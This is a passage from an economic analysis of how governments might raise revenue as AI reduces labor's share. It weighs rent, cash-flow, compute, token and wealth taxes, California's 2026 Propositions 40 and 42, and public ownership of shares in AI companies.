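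Such a tax would fall mostly on whoever owned land when the government announced it. A plot that earns $20,000 a year is worth $400,000 to an investor who wants a 5 percent return. A tax of $10,000 a year would cut its price to $200,000. The next buyer would pay less for the plot and so lose nothing, but the current owner might be a retired teacher who bought it with taxed wages. Assessors also have to separate the value of the land from the value of the house on it, and owners can use AI to contest their assessments cheaply.

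Korinek and Lockwood think rents will become a more important source of revenue as labor's share falls. Their examples include rents from radio spectrum, satellite orbital slots, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody else can copy, as well as monopoly profits, which could be large if a few companies dominate AI.

But high profits are not always rents. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion on developing an AI system, nine fail, and the tenth earns $100 billion. The winner seems to have made an excess profit of $90 billion, but the ten together only broke even. If investors had expected a heavy tax on the winner, they might not have funded any of the ten.

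A cash-flow tax avoids this by sharing losses as well as profits. At a rate of 25 percent, the government would pay each company $2.5 billion toward its costs and take $25 billion from the winner. It would collect nothing overall because there was no rent, but it would collect a quarter of any profit above that level. However, the government has to send money to companies that report losses. Britain did something similar with research relief for small firms, and lost about a quarter of the money to error and fraud in 2020–21. If AI makes false claims easier to write, a cash-flow tax could be expensive to police.

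### Computing power and AI services

A tax on computing power is attractive because data centers are large, use a lot of electricity and belong to relatively few companies. Loudoun County already collects enough property tax from them to lower residents' tax bills. But a company that faces a high tax in one country can build its next data center in another and still serve the same customers.

Korinek and Lockwood oppose such a tax in stage 1 because it would discourage investment that makes the economy more productive. They compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. This objection is standard in economics and applies to machines of any kind. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, which would have to pay the tax directly or through its suppliers, though the company had no input into the analysis.

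They are more favorable toward taxes on AI services that consumers buy, such as chatbot subscriptions or household help from a robot. One version is a token tax, which charges for each small unit of text or other output that a model produces. They would exempt business use so that the same product isn't taxed several times as it passes between companies.

That exemption would leave most of the AI that replaces workers untaxed. An insurer that closed its call center and bought an AI service would pay no token tax, and the government would get money only if the insurer's customers paid a consumption tax on their policies. The consumer market is also small compared with the cost of transfers. A 20 percent tax on all of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, including sales to businesses, would have raised $2.6 billion, less than a thousandth of the cost of the basic income.

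Fixed charges per token would also become outdated quickly. Two of the best models on the Vals AI test differed in price by a factor of 40, so a charge that is trivial for the more expensive model could be ruinous for the cheaper one. An ordinary sales tax on the price of the service would avoid this problem.

Korinek and Lockwood also give an argument for taxing machines. If a tax on robots made companies develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them, wages might hold up and fewer people would need transfers. The tax would work best while people still earn a good deal from work, and would do little once their labor had lost most of its value.

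### Wealth

A wealth tax taxes gains that income tax misses. The founder with $101 million in shares would owe it every year, whether or not she sold any, so she could not avoid the tax by borrowing and leaving the shares to her heirs. An annual tax of 1 percent on shares that return 5 percent takes a fifth of the return.

California voted on such a tax in November 2026. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on billionaires' net worth, mostly to pay for health care. Supporters proposed it after steep federal cuts to the state's health funding, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026). The count on November 9 was 52.9 percent against and 47.1 percent in favor, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

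Estimates of how much the measure would have raised varied widely. The union behind it estimated about $100 billion, as did an economics paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, estimated about $30 billion, partly because people who owned nearly 30 percent of the wealth had already left the state. After counting the income tax they would no longer pay, the paper concluded the state would end up $38.9 billion worse off.

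The Hoover figures imply about $69 billion in lost income tax. According to the drafter's paper, billionaires pay California about $3.2 billion a year. At that rate, the state would have to lose all of them for more than 20 years to lose $69 billion. Either the Hoover researchers think billionaires pay much more than $3.2 billion a year, or they expect those payments to grow quickly. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office thought the tax might reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year and would bring in "tens of billions of dollars" over several years.

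Even $100 billion would not go far. It would have paid every Californian $1,000 a month for about 11 weeks.

The state tried to keep people from avoiding the tax by moving away, so it applied the tax to anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* warned that opponents would probably challenge this in court. But the campaign was already public, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, started moving away before that date. When so few people owe a tax, two departures can noticeably reduce what it raises. These moves are not good evidence about a national tax, since Americans who move to another state still owe federal taxes. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed Proposition 40 but supports a federal minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million.

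Some billionaires also have little cash compared with their wealth. A founder with $10 billion in shares would have owed $500 million under Proposition 40. According to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, she could have paid over five years with an extra charge of 15 percent of the original amount, bringing her bill to $575 million. Mark Zuckerberg agreed to stay in California for eight years in exchange for nonvoting Meta shares, which he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company.

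Meta's shares have a market price, but an AI company that has not sold shares to the public is much harder to value. The IRS and Facebook once disagreed by a factor of three about the value of the same technology. An owner could use AI to produce a long, plausible case for a low valuation. Hoover notes that nine European countries have repealed their wealth taxes, partly because they cost so much to administer.

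In Korinek and Lockwood's model, an unexpected one-time tax on existing wealth is better than a regular tax on the returns to capital, because nobody can respond to it by saving less. They do not recommend one, partly because people would not believe the government would do it only once. California voters rejected Proposition 40, a billionaire tax, but the union behind it has said it will try again in 2028 (LAist, *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax*, 2026).

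It will first have to undo Proposition 42, which voters backed in the same election and which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. The measure was ahead by 2.6 percentage points with about 96 percent of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). Billionaires supplied most of the $159 million behind it (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, 2026). The ban might also rule out a state tax on owning AI models, since they are intellectual property.

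This makes it less likely that governments will change what they tax before a shortfall arrives. California has many of the country's AI fortunes, and its voters made them harder to tax. But Proposition 40 got 47 percent of the vote even though its opponents raised about ten times as much money as its supporters, and the vote took place before AI had caused mass unemployment.

### Public ownership of shares

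A government can also get a share of profits by owning part of the companies that make them. If a public fund owns 1 percent of Microsoft, it gets 1 percent of the dividends. That share does not depend on whether Microsoft booked the profit in Ireland or Washington State, how quickly it deducted the cost of its data centers or what prices its subsidiaries charged each other. Officials do not have to measure taxable profit, because the company pays all its shareholders the same dividend per share.

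Public ownership of shares could be especially useful for countries without large AI companies. Much of the revenue from the global minimum tax goes to the low-tax countries where multinationals book their profits, but a German public fund can buy American shares like any other investor. Norway's oil fund already owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares.

The shares would be hard to pay for. At a return of 5 percent, the $12,000 basic income would require a fund of about $84 trillion, more than two and a half times American GDP. If the government borrowed the money, it would keep only the return above the interest it paid. Borrowing $1 trillion at 4 percent and earning 5 percent would gain it $10 billion a year, and it would bear the risk that the shares fall. Share prices already reflect the profits investors expect from AI, so the fund would do very well only if AI turned out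 to be more profitable than they expect.

The fund could still be good insurance. AI profits would probably be higher than expected if wages shrank faster than expected, so the fund would grow when the government most needed money. If AI fell short of expectations, the fund would earn less, but more people would still have jobs and pay tax on their wages.

Governments could get shares more cheaply by accepting them from companies in place of cash taxes, though companies would resist this as much as they resist other taxes. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share any exceptionally large profits. These cost taxpayers nothing, but they are voluntary, and a company might try to get out of a promise that had become worth trillions of dollars. Universal basic capital would give people their own shares in AI companies, though some would presumably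 sell them early, perhaps to the investors who already own the most.

If a public fund owns shares in an AI company, a founder who controls the company could still divert profits from the fund by having the company buy chips at an inflated price from another company that she owns alone. The fund would lose money, just as a tax authority does when a corporate group shifts profit. Other large investors would also want to stop her, and could sue. A company can also keep its profits and pay no dividend for years. The fund's shares should then become more valuable, but the fund would have to sell some to pay for transfers.

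Many people would worry more about politics than about leakage. A government that owns a large part of an AI company has a reason to protect it from competitors and regulate it lightly. Politicians might also tell the company where to build or whom to employ. The fund could prevent some of this by holding nonvoting shares, but it would then have less power to stop a founder from diverting profits. The fund would also need to buy most of its shares before AI profits soared, when taxes on wages still raised plenty of revenue and voters saw little need for a fund.
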